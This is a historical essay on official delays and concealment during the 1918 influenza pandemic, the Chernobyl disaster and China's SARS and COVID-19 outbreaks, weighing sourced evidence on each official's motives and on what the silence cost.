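The United States had harsh laws but no general system for approving news in advance. The Sedition Act of May 1918 set prison terms of up to 20 years for "disloyal" language about the government or armed forces and for trying to obstruct the sale of war bonds. The act didn't mention disease, but it might have made an editor hesitate to criticize a bond rally. The Committee on Public Information, a propaganda agency President Woodrow Wilson had created in 1917, asked editors to censor themselves.

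In Britain, the Press Bureau sent editors confidential instructions called D notices. Monger (2021), in *The Press Bureau, ‘D’ Notices, and Official Control*, examined nearly all of the 747 notices and found that most protected military secrets. A few concerned morale, including one in 1917 that asked papers not to worsen people's fears by describing anxious crowds sheltering in the London Underground. Monger describes notices about strikes, carrier pigeons and the weather, but none about influenza.

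British editors often played down the disease without being told to. Prime Minister David Lloyd George caught influenza in Manchester in September 1918, and his valet later said that it had been "touch and go". *Regulating the 1918–19 Pandemic* (Honigsbaum, 2013) recounts that the Manchester Guardian called his illness a "severe chill", while The Times held back several medical bulletins until he was recovering.

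Newspapers still printed plenty of bad news about the epidemic during the war. On 3 July the Birmingham Mail reported "a large number of deaths" and warned readers about complications (Gauld, 2018, *On This Day, 3 July 1918*). A London message dated 2 July, which a New Zealand paper reprinted in *Affairs in Britain* (1918), said that influenza had seriously cut coal output in the north-east and that an aeroplane works had 500 cases. A censor determined to hide the epidemic would surely have stopped that message, since it was useful to Germany as well as bad for morale. Honigsbaum counted 17 articles about influenza in The Times in June and July and 93 in October and November, and the war continued for most of that time.

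France and Germany controlled their newspapers more directly. By mid-1918 German authorities had banned 174 papers temporarily or permanently, according to Eicher's *A Provincial Pandemic* (2025). In Paris, Le Populaire complained that it was humiliating to assume the French were so cowardly that they would tremble at news of an epidemic. Yet Eicher found that relatively uncensored newspapers in neutral Switzerland reported no more about the scale of the pandemic. In September one Swiss daily mentioned influenza 22 times, never on the front page. Shortages of paper and journalists, confused doctors and a preference for local news seem to explain much of the poor coverage. The comparison is imperfect, because Swiss editors may have depended on censored neighbours for foreign news.

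### Philadelphia's parade

Philadelphia had an early encounter with the disease in June 1918, when health officials quarantined a British ship whose crew had severe influenza and pneumonia. About a quarter of the two dozen sailors taken to hospital died, according to Higgins (2019) in *Homefront Casualties*, but no epidemic followed.

In early September, sailors from Boston brought influenza to Philadelphia's Navy Yard. Wilmer Krusen, the city's director of public health, and a colleague announced that there was "no fear of an epidemic". Influenza Encyclopedia's *Philadelphia, Pennsylvania* records that on 18 September Krusen reserved 150 hospital beds for the navy. The next day, he and the public learned that the yard had sent 400 new cases to the Naval Hospital in three days, but he still predicted few deaths.

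On 21 September the city's Board of Health began requiring doctors to report influenza cases. Krusen was also getting reassuring news. The local naval commander thought the worst was over, and Paul Lewis, a scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, announced that he had identified the cause as Pfeiffer's bacillus, a known bacterium. According to the announcement, this gave doctors "absolute knowledge" for the fight. The cause was actually a virus, which nobody isolated from people until 1933.

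Philadelphia planned a parade for 28 September to open the Fourth Liberty Loan, a national drive to sell war bonds. Penn Nursing's *1918 Flu timeline* records that doctors and public health experts objected, and that hospitals admitted 200 influenza patients, 123 of them civilians, shortly before the parade. The historian John Barry writes in *The Great Influenza* (2004) that the physician Howard Anders told reporters the parade would spread the disease, but no newspaper quoted his warning. If so, this is a better example of self-censorship than any reporting on the prime minister's chill, because readers could have acted on Anders's warning.

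Krusen let the parade go ahead, and about 200,000 people watched it. That afternoon's Evening Bulletin praised it on the front page. Roads to the Great War (2021) notes that a story deep inside the same issue reported 118 new cases in a day and a warning from Krusen that the epidemic might "get beyond control" if people were careless.

Two days later he announced that the epidemic had reached civilians, according to Smithsonian Magazine. City and state officials met that day but agreed only to send a circular on prevention and treatment. On 3 October the state health commissioner closed theatres and saloons, and the Board of Health closed schools and churches. Higgins puts the deaths at more than 1,100 in the first week after the parade, roughly 3,000 in the second and well over 4,000 in the third. The epidemic eventually killed more than 13,000 people in the city.

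The parade probably spread the virus widely, but it can't explain all of this. Victims typically died about ten days after falling ill, so most of those who died in the first week must have caught influenza before the parade. Many other American towns also held Liberty Loan parades that day.

Influenza Encyclopedia defends Krusen as a "Pollyanna" rather than a liar. It argues that he could not have foreseen the surge, because the city had only a few dozen civilian cases on the eve of the parade, and that only the mayor could legally cancel the event. The case count is doubtful, since hospitals had just admitted 123 civilians. The legal argument is stronger, especially since the mayor was facing a charge of conspiracy to murder and, according to Stetler, was giving the city little attention. But Krusen didn't need the power to cancel the parade to tell people to stay away.

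None of these accounts quotes Krusen's reason. Stetler stresses the lack of direction from City Hall, and Influenza Encyclopedia stresses patriotism and the pressure to sell bonds. The second explanation seems stronger if Krusen's warning about carelessness showed real concern, because he still made an exception for a patriotic crowd. Cancelling might not have reduced bond sales much. After the closures, nearly 200 speakers with megaphones and cowbells toured the neighbourhoods instead, and Stetler reports that the city still met its pledge.

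### Would closing sooner have saved lives?

Researchers often compare Philadelphia with St. Louis, which closed its schools and banned gatherings much sooner. *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) reports that closures came 16 days after the first reported civilian cases in Philadelphia and two days after them in St. Louis. In 14 extra days, an influenza epidemic could double three to five times. Across 17 cities, those that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about half as high as those that didn't. Their total deaths were only about 20% lower, and the evidence for that difference was weaker.

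*Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, a larger study by Markel, Lipman and colleagues from the same year, measured excess deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 43 cities over 24 weeks. Because first cases are hard to date, it counted each city's response time from when the weekly excess death rate passed twice the normal death rate. A negative response time means that the city acted before then.

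| City | Response time (days) | Total days of measures | Excess deaths per 100,000, first peak week | Excess deaths per 100,000, 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 8 | 51 | 250 | 748 |
| St. Louis | 1 | 143 | 30 | 358 |
| New York | −11 | 73 | 90 | 452 |
| Pittsburgh | 7 | 53 | 131 | 807 |
| Grand Rapids | 17 | 62 | 15 | 211 |

Cities that responded sooner generally took longer to reach their peak (a rank correlation of −0.74, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Response time was much more weakly correlated with total deaths (0.37). Grand Rapids, for example, responded late but had the fewest deaths of the 43 cities.

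The most persuasive evidence comes from cities that had two peaks in deaths. Deaths fell after these cities introduced measures and typically rose again after they lifted them. Markel and colleagues found no city that had a second peak while its first measures were still in force. Because each of these cities can be compared with itself, differences in wealth or housing between cities matter less.

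The comparison between Philadelphia and St. Louis is weaker evidence. Influenza reached the East Coast first, and St. Louis acted ten days after Philadelphia's parade, when its officials could read about what had happened there and in Boston. Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, estimated that the measures in St. Louis and a few other cities cut transmission by up to 30–50%, but also found signs that people everywhere reduced their contacts without orders when deaths were high. CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* quotes a critic who objected that nobody will ever know what people really did. Hatchett replied that the outcome matters more than which change in behaviour produced it. That answer is fair when planning for the next pandemic, but less so when estimating how many deaths one official's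 delay caused.

The records are also disputed. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, Barry (2007) challenged the evidence that New York had enforced a strict quarantine.

If Philadelphia had matched St. Louis's death rate, about 7,000 fewer people would have died. That is an upper guess at how many deaths resulted from acting late, because the cities differed in many other ways.

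### Two decisions made for the war

In two other cases, the people who made the decision cited the war as their reason. Arthur Newsholme was the chief medical officer of the Local Government Board, which oversaw public health in England and Wales. On 13 November 1918, two days after the Armistice, he told the Royal Society of Medicine that he had considered issuing a memorandum about influenza that summer but had shelved it. He said there were "national circumstances in which the major duty is to 'carry on'".

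Newsholme's explanation is good evidence of a motive because he was discussing his own decision only months later, though he was also defending himself. But carrying on meant keeping people at work, which is a different aim from keeping up their morale. Honigsbaum adds that Newsholme was short of staff and had little faith in preventive measures. More than half of Britain's medical personnel were on military duties. The board had foreseen this problem and in 1916 had asked the Treasury for a reserve of medical staff for epidemics (Honigsbaum, 2024, *Influenza*).

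Newsholme also advised the public in June, telling the Daily Mail that people with symptoms should go to bed at once and stay isolated for at least four or five days. A formal memorandum would have carried more weight, but the summer wave was mild, so the lack of one then probably led to few deaths. About 64% of Britain's estimated 228,000 influenza deaths came in the last three months of 1918.

American officials knew far more about the danger when they made their decision about troopships. By the end of September, influenza or pneumonia had put some 14,000 men in hospital at Camp Devens, near Boston, and 757 had died. The army cancelled its October draft call for 142,000 men, but it kept sending soldiers to France. The troopship Leviathan reached Brest on 8 October with 2,000 cases and 80 deaths.

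Early that month, President Wilson asked the army's chief of staff, Peyton March, whether to halt the sailings until the epidemic was under control. March said no. In his memoir, *The Nation at War* (1932), he recalled arguing that a soldier who died on the voyage had played his part as surely as one who died in France, and that a halt would encourage a weakening enemy. March published this account 14 years later, but he was proud of the decision and had no obvious reason to make his motive sound harsher than it was.

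Doctors could see that a packed ship was dangerous without identifying the virus. After an outbreak on another troopship in 1918, an official inquiry blamed crowding and bad ventilation as well as the virulence of the infection, according to *Pandemic Influenza Outbreak on a Troop Ship*. When March refused, he could not count on the war ending about five weeks later. He weighed one set of deaths against another and accepted the risk on the ships.

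### How much delay is left for morale?

Officials in 1918 had few formal emergency powers, and the measures that came late were usually advice or local closures. WHO did not exist, and neither Britain nor the United States had a national procedure for declaring a health emergency. Until that autumn, most American doctors did not have to report influenza.

It is also unclear how much officials should have expected. *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics* finds that health authorities quickly recognised a pandemic like that of 1889–90 and expected its second wave to be virulent. Honigsbaum, however, describes British doctors as baffled at first by the connection between the mild summer wave and the lethal autumn one. The two accounts could both be accurate if they describe different doctors.

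Many doctors believed that fear weakened the body's resistance, so reassurance was also medical advice. In June, the Daily Mail's medical correspondent told readers to keep "a cheery outlook on life", saying that depressed people caught influenza more easily. An official who believed this could calm the public to protect its health, regardless of the war.

In Philadelphia, 12 days passed between the order to report cases and the closures. The delay in the first week is fairly easy to excuse, given what Lewis and the naval commander were saying. By 28 September, Krusen was warning that the epidemic might get out of control, and the war is the most likely reason the parade went ahead. The war explains the next five days of delay less well. The parade was over, and the officials who met on 30 September may have been slow to see how fast cases were rising.

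In Britain, military doctors were writing to one another confidentially about a more virulent influenza in August, but civilians did not hear officially that the disease had returned until early October. The war explains much of the delay, though probably more through military secrecy than concern for morale, since no army wants its enemy to know how many of its soldiers are sick. The Times and the Daily Mail took up the story after Glasgow's medical officer reported 131 deaths from influenza and pneumonia. By 10 October, a month before the Armistice, the Mail was telling readers that the new influenza appeared to be "of a more virulent type".

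## What did Soviet leaders hide after Chernobyl, from whom and why?

Soviet leaders in 1986 controlled the news media far more completely than the British or American government had in 1918. On 26 April a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, about 130 kilometres from Kiev. The Politburo, the committee of Communist Party leaders that ran the country, told the public almost three days later, in a notice of a few sentences.

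Some of the Politburo's papers have since become public, but many official records in Moscow remain closed to nearly everyone, according to Binghamton University. The chronology below comes mainly from *Władze Związku Sowieckiego wobec katastrofy czarnobylskiej* ("The Soviet Authorities and the Chernobyl Disaster"), a Polish historian's study of Party documents (Dworaczek, 2020).

| Moment | Chernobyl, 1986 |
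|---|---|
| First signal | 26 April, 01:23: the reactor explodes |
| Recognition in Moscow | 27 April, about 07:00: a government commission at the site reports how serious the accident is |
| Formal declaration (nearest equivalent) | 26 April, before noon: the prime minister appoints that commission |
| Protective action | 27 April, early afternoon: buses evacuate Pripyat, the plant's city |
| Public acknowledgement | 28 April, evening: a short notice on television. 14 May: Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, speaks about the accident in public for the first time |

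### The first day

On the Saturday of the explosion, leaders in Moscow were working from false reports. The plant's director, Viktor Brukhanov, insisted the reactor was intact. The Energy Ministry's first report to the Party leadership stated that the core was being cooled and that health officials thought evacuation was unnecessary, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington. Gorbachev's later claim that he had been told the reactor was intact is self-serving, but the ministry's report supports it.

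Dworaczek attributes the plant's low radiation figures to its instruments. Geist's *Political Fallout* (2014), a study based on Ukrainian archives, notes that the working meters could measure no more than 1,000 microroentgens an hour. The KGB therefore reported radiation of "up to" that level, when it was about 10,000 times higher. Inadequate meters were partly to blame, but a meter at its maximum shows that radiation is at least that high, and the director of a nuclear plant should have known this. After 10:00 that morning, the director, Brukhanov, signed a report with figures that were far too low. The scale of the catastrophe was increasingly obvious by then, according to Higginbotham's *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*.

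At 20:00 on the day of the explosion, the Ukrainian government secretly ordered preparations to evacuate Pripyat. The buses left the next afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion, so roughly half of the delay came before the order. Geist argues that civil defence officers urged the authorities to warn people and move them quickly, while the Party and the KGB worried more about their legitimacy than about public health.

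Vladimir Gubarev, science editor of the Party newspaper Pravda, gave another reason in a secret letter translated by the National Security Archive. He wrote that standing instructions left the decision to local leaders, but "nobody was willing to take the responsibility". Gubarev reached the area only on 4 May, and his claim that the radiation in Pripyat was obvious within an hour is hard to reconcile with his complaint that civil defence had no working dosimeters. His explanation is still plausible. A local official would have been in serious trouble for evacuating a city of 45,000 unnecessarily, and if he waited for the commission he could say that Moscow had decided.

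### The Politburo meeting of 28 April

When the Politburo met on Monday, Vladimir Dolgikh, the Party secretary responsible for energy, reported one person dead, one missing, 130 with radiation poisoning and about 40,000 evacuated. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), a translation of the official working copy, records what the members then said about informing the public.

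Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly. Yegor Ligachev and Alexander Yakovlev, two other senior Party figures, agreed, as did Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB. The conflict Geist describes between civil defence and the KGB may have occurred in Ukraine on the first day, but nobody at this meeting argued for silence.

The members did mention several reasons for caution. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, asked for wording that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic", and nobody objected. He also suggested giving friendly countries special information because they bought Soviet nuclear equipment. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public came first. He also said that the country could not give up nuclear power. Chebrikov remarked that the population was calm but that only a small circle knew about the accident. His comment reads like habit, since he treated people's ignorance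 as part of the situation to be managed.

Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. He spoke of discovery as something still to come, and nobody in the record mentions Sweden. This casts doubt on the common claim, repeated in *The Lasting Effects of the Post-Chernobyl Parade* (Golinkin, 2016), that Swedish inquiries forced the Kremlin to speak, although Sweden did detect the fallout that day and its diplomats asked Moscow about it without success. The head of the Soviet weather service had warned the leadership on Sunday that other countries would detect the radiation. Expecting discovery may have been enough to make the leaders speak, as in Laxminarayan and Malani's model, where silence is worth less as outsiders grow more suspicious. The Swedish inquiries could still have hurried the notice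 out that evening.

Gorbachev had proposed telling people that there had been an explosion. The notice instead reported an "accident" that had damaged a reactor, and added that the authorities were helping the victims and had set up a commission. It didn't mention the radiation or the evacuation, and gave no casualty figures or advice. The main television news ran it as the 21st item, Dworaczek found, and one Ukrainian newspaper printed it between football results and a chess report. The members had agreed to announce the accident quickly, but Gromyko prevailed on what the notice would say. Dolgikh had just told the meeting about the casualties and the evacuation, so uncertainty about the cause can't explain these omissions.

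Moscow had the commission's report by about seven on Sunday morning but did not announce the accident for another day and a half. The record gives no reason for this delay either.

### One text for home and another for abroad

On 29 April Soviet leaders approved separate texts for the domestic press, for capitalist governments and for socialist ones, according to the National Security Archive's *Protocol #1 Session of the CC CPSU Politburo Operational Group* (1986). In the new press notice, they admitted two deaths and the evacuation. They also told foreign governments, but not Soviet citizens, that radioactive material was spreading in several directions and that radiation exceeded the permitted levels, though supposedly not by enough to require special protection.

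Soviet leaders gave foreigners worse news than they gave their own citizens, which suggests that standing abroad was not their main worry. Dworaczek attributes the difference to fear of unrest at home. That is probably right, though the leaders also had little to lose by admitting the news to foreigners, who could measure the fallout themselves. No treaty yet required the Soviet Union to notify its neighbours. Governments agreed on one, the Convention on Early Notification, later that year.

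Soviet leaders' concern for the country's image was clearer in May. At a press conference on 6 May, officials accused the West of spreading panic. They also carefully planned a visit by Hans Blix, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who saw the plant briefly from a helicopter and then reassured reporters. Gorbachev later said he had delayed his broadcast until he knew more. Dworaczek partly accepts this explanation but suspects that fear of panic also contributed and that Gorbachev may not have wanted to be associated with the disaster. Gorbachev had left most of the work to his prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, and did not visit the plant until February 1989, according to Aspects of History's *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*.

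People were alarmed despite the official silence. By 30 April, police informants in three Ukrainian cities, including Kiev, had heard talk of up to 600 deaths. Gubarev blamed the panic in Kiev mainly on the lack of information, and said it grew when people learned that the leaders' families were leaving. He saw less panic in the surrounding region, where the local Party secretary kept officials informed, but this is one observer's comparison. However, *Top Secret Chernobyl*, the second volume of the document collection (Savranskaya, 2020), cites a Swedish report that people in Sweden were not always satisfied even with "complete openness", because the information kept changing and the units of measurement were confusing.

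### Did Moscow order the May Day parade in Kiev?

Radiation in Kiev began to rise sharply on 30 April, and the city held its May Day parade the next day, with children taking part. According to many accounts, Moscow ordered Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, the head of Ukraine's Communist Party, to hold the parade. In the most dramatic version, he arrived late and told aides that Gorbachev had threatened to expel him from the Party if he bungled it. That version is hearsay, and Shcherbytsky died in February 1990, before he could testify about the disaster.

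Valentyna Shevchenko, who headed the presidium of Ukraine's parliament in 1986, said in 2011 that Moscow had insisted on the parade. She was well placed to know, but she was speaking 25 years later, and Geist notes that her statements contradict one another. She also had a reason to protect Shcherbytsky. In a memoir extract, *Valentyna Shevchenko on Her Leading the Presidium of the Supreme Council* (Shevchenko, 2005), she recalls that he picked her for the post over a rival. An order from Moscow would also reduce her own share of the blame.

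Gorbachev's account is more credible because it reflects badly on him. Twenty years after the accident, he said that the authorities should have cancelled the parades, and that fear of panic in a city of millions had influenced the decision to hold them. This implies that Moscow had a say, but not that it overruled anyone in Kiev. The minutes of the Politburo's crisis group for 29 and 30 April don't mention the parade. The National Security Archive's *Protocol #2 Session of the CC CPSU Politburo Operational Group* (1986) records that the group heard on 30 April that radiation was generally falling, although fallout had reached Poland and might spread to Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania.

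There is fairly good evidence that Moscow wanted the parades to go ahead, weak evidence of a direct order with a threat, and almost none that Shcherbytsky asked to cancel. He may not have needed an order. Gubarev kept hearing officials in Kiev say they had no instructions from the centre, and officials waiting for permission to cancel a parade would hold it by default. Shcherbytsky reportedly brought his grandson along. Like Gummer's burger, this suggests that he either thought the danger was small or was willing to take a risk to look as if he did.

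### What stayed secret after the announcement

An 8 May circular for Party propagandists claimed that the population was being "promptly and fully informed", but Geist points out that it also told its readers to "destroy after reading".

Some of the later secrecy concerned health. On 21 May the deputy health minister, Oleg Shchepin, sent a coded telegram about patients who had been exposed to radiation but showed no signs of acute radiation sickness. According to Higginbotham, he told Ukrainian doctors to record a nervous complaint called "vascular dystonia" and leave radiation out of the diagnosis. Omitting the exposure made its effects harder to study later, and was unjustified even though some of these patients may have had anxiety.

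Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament who copied the crisis group's secret minutes in 1991, writes in an essay for the National Security Archive that mass hospital discharges began after 12 May because patients counted as healthy under new exposure limits. The health ministry had raised the permitted exposure tenfold on 8 May, and fiftyfold in special cases, and 10,198 people were in hospital on 12 May. The timing fits her account, but governments commonly allow higher doses in an emergency, and hospitals may have admitted many of these people only for observation. The telegram is better evidence of concealment because it contained instructions to doctors on what to leave out.

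The government also hid the fault in the reactor. On 3 July Boris Shcherbina, who had led the commission at the site, told the Politburo that the staff had broken safety rules but that RBMK reactors, the type used at Chernobyl, were "potentially dangerous" by design. RBMKs had had 381 emergency shutdowns in five years, according to Savranskaya. The KGB then circulated a list of 26 classified topics, beginning with information revealing the true reasons for the accident. In 1987 a Soviet court convicted several individuals of causing it, and that September Shcherbina approved a decree withholding almost all data on contamination, including where radiation exceeded permitted levels.

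Fear of panic is a less convincing motive here, since the emergency in Kiev had passed. The government had other reactors of the same type running and intended to keep expanding nuclear power. It also cared about its reputation. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (1986) quotes Gorbachev as saying on 3 July that "we should not let people scorn us, the Politburo". Habit probably contributed too, because the RBMK descended from reactors that made plutonium for weapons, and Soviet officials were used to keeping such designs secret.

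That habit had already kept warnings from people who could have used them. A 1983 KGB memo called the Chernobyl plant and two others extremely dangerous, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Chernobyl nuclear accident*. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reports that the KGB sent its findings about construction flaws to Party bodies but not to the ministry or to specialists.

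### What did the silence cost?

Thirty-one people died as a direct result of the accident, 28 of them from acute radiation sickness. An earlier announcement would not have saved them. Wider estimates range from about 4,000 eventual deaths, in a United Nations study, to 200,000 by 2004, according to Greenpeace. These estimates cover the effects of all the radiation the reactor released, so they don't show how much harm the secrecy caused.

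The officials' silence probably did the most harm through radioactive iodine. Cows eat it with contaminated grass, children drink it in milk, and it collects in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the first weeks matter most. Families could have cut their children's exposure by avoiding fresh local milk if someone had told them to. On 8 May the state agriculture committee reported internally that milk in several districts was unfit to drink, but safe if made into cheese or butter, or into powder and stored for a month. Dworaczek doubts that such processing was enough. Storing the powder was sound advice for iodine, which would lose more than nine-tenths of its radioactivity in a month, but it would do almost nothing about caesium, which lasts for decades. The delay was a larger problem, because about two-thirds of the iodine released on the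 first day had decayed by 8 May, and some of that decay had happened inside children's bodies.

Potassium iodide also protects the thyroid by filling it with harmless iodine, but only if people take it promptly. Poland gave iodine to 18.5 million people, including 10.5 million children. The Soviet authorities distributed it in Pripyat on 27 April and also in Bryansk, in Russia, but the crisis group did not order 130 tonnes of liquid for possible use until 7 May. Soviet civil defence kits contained iodide tablets, so Dworaczek goes too far in inferring that the country had no stocks, but there may well have been too few tablets for millions of people. The Soviet Union therefore lacked an iodine programme partly because it lacked the capacity for one. Secrecy made the problem worse, because officials could not hand out tablets to a whole region without saying why.

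Poland's response shows that a neighbouring communist government could act quickly with much less information. We can't use it to estimate how many cancers similar action would have prevented in Soviet children, because Poland received far less fallout than the worst-hit parts of Ukraine and Belarus. Dworaczek also cites only a newspaper interview with a professor and a web article for his statement that the Polish programme reduced thyroid disease.

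Doctors diagnosed about 16,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 in people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. Some of these would have occurred anyway, and intensive screening found others that might have gone unnoticed. Some of the cancers that radiation did cause came from doses that children received before any warning could have reached them. Better information and iodine might have prevented the rest, whose number is unknown but could be large. Yaroshinskaya quotes a Soviet deputy prosecutor-general who reported that 160,000 children under seven lived in the area with the most radioactive iodine and that 17% of children there had received thyroid doses above 100 rem. That is about 27,000 children with a dose high enough to raise their risk of cancer considerably.

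The government also lost credibility, though the effect was slow to show. The CIA's *Chernobyl'* (1987) judged that Moscow had contained most of the political and economic damage within a year. Another CIA study, *The Chernobyl' Accident*, found that rumours persisted despite official assurances about cancer and that citizens were reluctant to believe promises of safer reactors. People disbelieved even accurate statements. In early May 1986, an American intelligence memo called the Soviet figure of two deaths "preposterous", although it was correct for the first day.

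## Why did China report late in 2003 and again in 2020?

By the spring of 2003, the Chinese government had spent months playing down severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a type of pneumonia. Commentators were asking whether the new disease would become "China's Chernobyl", and some observers expected the scandal to bring far-reaching political change. Fewsmith, in *China's Response to SARS*, thought such change unlikely in the near term. The government did, however, rebuild its disease reporting, creating an online system to stop local officials from concealing outbreaks. In December 2019, a related virus in the city of Wuhan tested that system.

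Comparing the two outbreaks is fairly useful, even with only two cases. The same party was in power both times, and both outbreaks overlapped with a season of political meetings. By 2019 the reporting system had changed, but China also had much better laboratories, and its officials worked under a more repressive leadership.

### Five months of SARS

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. Yanzhong Huang's chapter in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) describes what officials did next. Health workers had noticed a "strange disease" by mid-December. On 27 January 2003, a team of experts from the province and the national Ministry of Health sent the provincial health bureau a report on the disease. The report was marked "top secret", so only the bureau's most senior officials could open it, and none was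 available for three days. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most staff were away for the Lunar New Year.

Under the state secrets rules, any outbreak of infectious disease was secret until the ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or journalist who disclosed an outbreak before then could get into serious trouble. The law on infectious diseases didn't require local officials to report SARS, because SARS wasn't on its fixed list of diseases. Officials who said nothing in January were therefore following the rules, so their silence is poor evidence of motive.

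On 8 February people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, began texting one another about a "deadly flu". Three days later provincial officials acknowledged 305 cases. The city government announced that the illness was "comprehensively" under control, and on 23 February the provincial propaganda bureau stopped news coverage again. The National People's Congress, China's parliament, was about to meet in Beijing to install a new government.

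SARS reached Beijing by the start of March. The doctors who admitted the first patient knew little about the disease, because the January report was secret and Guangdong had therefore been unable to discuss the disease with other provinces. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases. On 9 April his deputy, Ma Xiaowei, gave the number as 22 and said, "Today, the numbers I report are correct." The same day Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in Beijing, said he knew of at least 120 cases in three of the city's military hospitals alone. He had emailed two television stations, which did not act on his letter, but *Time* magazine published the story. On 20 April China's leaders removed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, and officials raised the city's count from 37 to 339.

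The secret report did not mention that the disease seemed highly contagious, and on 18 February the chief virologist of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) blamed chlamydia, a bacterium, after examining only two samples. This scientific confusion can't explain the false totals of April, because patients can be counted without knowing the cause of their disease.

Jiang said that medical staff in Beijing's military hospitals heard about the dangers of SARS in early March and were instructed not to publicise them in case this interfered with the congress. Jiang had retired and may have learned this from colleagues, but he said it at the time and had nothing obvious to gain. According to the Institute of Medicine chapter, Guangdong's government had also considered how an announcement would affect the local economy.

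Zhang's responsibility is less clear than his dismissal suggests. The army controlled 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals and withheld their figures from his ministry until mid-April. Fewsmith relays a report that the premier complained about the military's silence on 7 April, and that Zhang apparently knew of the situation but could not control it. If so, Zhang was at fault for vouching for numbers he knew were incomplete, but other people did most of the hiding.

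### A system to get round local officials

After SARS infected more than 5,300 people in mainland China and killed 349, the government built the Contagious Disease National Direct Reporting System, which began operating in 2004. According to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, the system was meant to prevent a repeat of the slow, patchy reporting of 2003, which local leaders had made worse by their reluctance to share bad news.

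Liu (2021), in *For Whom the Warning System Tolls*, explains that when a hospital enters a case in the reporting system, disease control centres at every level, including China CDC in Beijing, can see it immediately, without anyone in between having to pass it on. If hospitals in one area enter more than five cases of unexplained pneumonia, China CDC must send people to investigate. By the end of 2011 the system covered 98% of hospitals and other medical institutions at county level and above, and researchers at China CDC credited it with a major role in detecting human cases of avian influenza.

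The reform covered only reports sent to Beijing. The International Health Regulations governed what Beijing then told the world. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing International Infectious Disease Outbreaks to Protect Public Health* shows that phones and the internet carried the first news of SARS, and WHO's members revised the regulations afterward, in 2005. China CDC could read the reports but had no authority to publish them. That authority belonged to the health ministry and later to its successor, the National Health Commission.

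The reform also left local officials in charge of the people who were supposed to report. Each city and province has its own disease control centre, which answers to the local health commission, not China CDC. In a 2004 Institute of Medicine chapter, Huang warned that the same pattern of cover-up and inaction was likely to recur without deeper political change. That warning deserves more weight than the many similar judgements made after 2020, because Huang could not have known about Wuhan.

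### How Wuhan's cases went round the system

On 26 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a respiratory specialist at a Wuhan hospital, noticed four patients with an unusual pneumonia and reported them to local health authorities the next day. By 29 December she had seven such patients, more than enough to trigger an automatic investigation if the hospital had entered them in the national system as unexplained pneumonia. Instead the cases were reported to the district and then to the city and provincial health commissions, which set up their own investigation.

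Dali Yang, a political scientist whose book *Wuhan* (2024) reconstructs these weeks, told Peaple (2024) that nobody used the reporting network for the first cases. China CDC's director, Gao Fu, learned of them online on 30 December, after internal notices from Wuhan's health commission leaked. Late that night, the National Health Commission ordered experts to leave for Wuhan in the morning, The Japan Times (2020) reports. The leak prompted this response within hours, after the official system had failed to do so in three days.

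Feng Zijian, a deputy head of China CDC, later said that Wuhan's health commission had "not activated that expeditiously" the direct reporting system, according to The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020). China CDC also said that the many levels in the reporting chain had slowed the news. Liu points out that this makes little sense, because the system existed to remove those levels. Feng's remark suggests that hospitals were waiting for the city's permission to use a system designed to work without it.

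Doctors who shared the news with colleagues got into trouble. Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, circled the words "SARS coronavirus" on a patient's laboratory results and sent a photograph to colleagues. It reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, who warned his former classmates in a private chat group. The hospital's disciplinary committee severely reprimanded Ai. On 2 January national television reported that the police had punished eight people for spreading rumours, and the next day police made Li sign a promise to stop. He died of COVID-19 in February. Yang called the effect of the broadcast the "intimidation of an entire profession" in *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), an Associated Press investigation published by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

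These reprimands are good evidence that Wuhan officials wanted to control the news, but they don't prove that the officials knew how dangerous the virus was. A local government used to policing rumours might have silenced a false alarm in the same way.

### Two weeks without a new case

Wuhan announced 27 cases on 31 December and 59 by 5 January. On 11 January, when laboratory tests were available, it announced 41, and that number did not change for days. China CDC's internal bulletins, which the Associated Press obtained, recorded no new cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January, although hundreds of patients were going to hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere. Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, was holding its two biggest political meetings of the year during the same period.

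Shangguan, Wang and Sun (2020), in *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China*, conclude that Hubei's health commission concealed the epidemic. They contrast the 41 reported cases with a model's estimate of 1,723 infections by 12 January. That gap is weak evidence of concealment, because doctors miss most infections early in any epidemic, especially mild ones. A count that stays flat for days while hospital wards fill up is harder to explain without concealment.

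Even so, the timing can't prove that the meetings kept the case count from rising. Hubei's meetings ended on about 16 January, and in the same few days Beijing distributed test kits and relaxed the criteria for confirming a case. Wuhan then reported four new cases on 17 January, 17 the next day and 136 the day after. Either the end of the meetings or the changes in testing and confirmation could have produced that jump.

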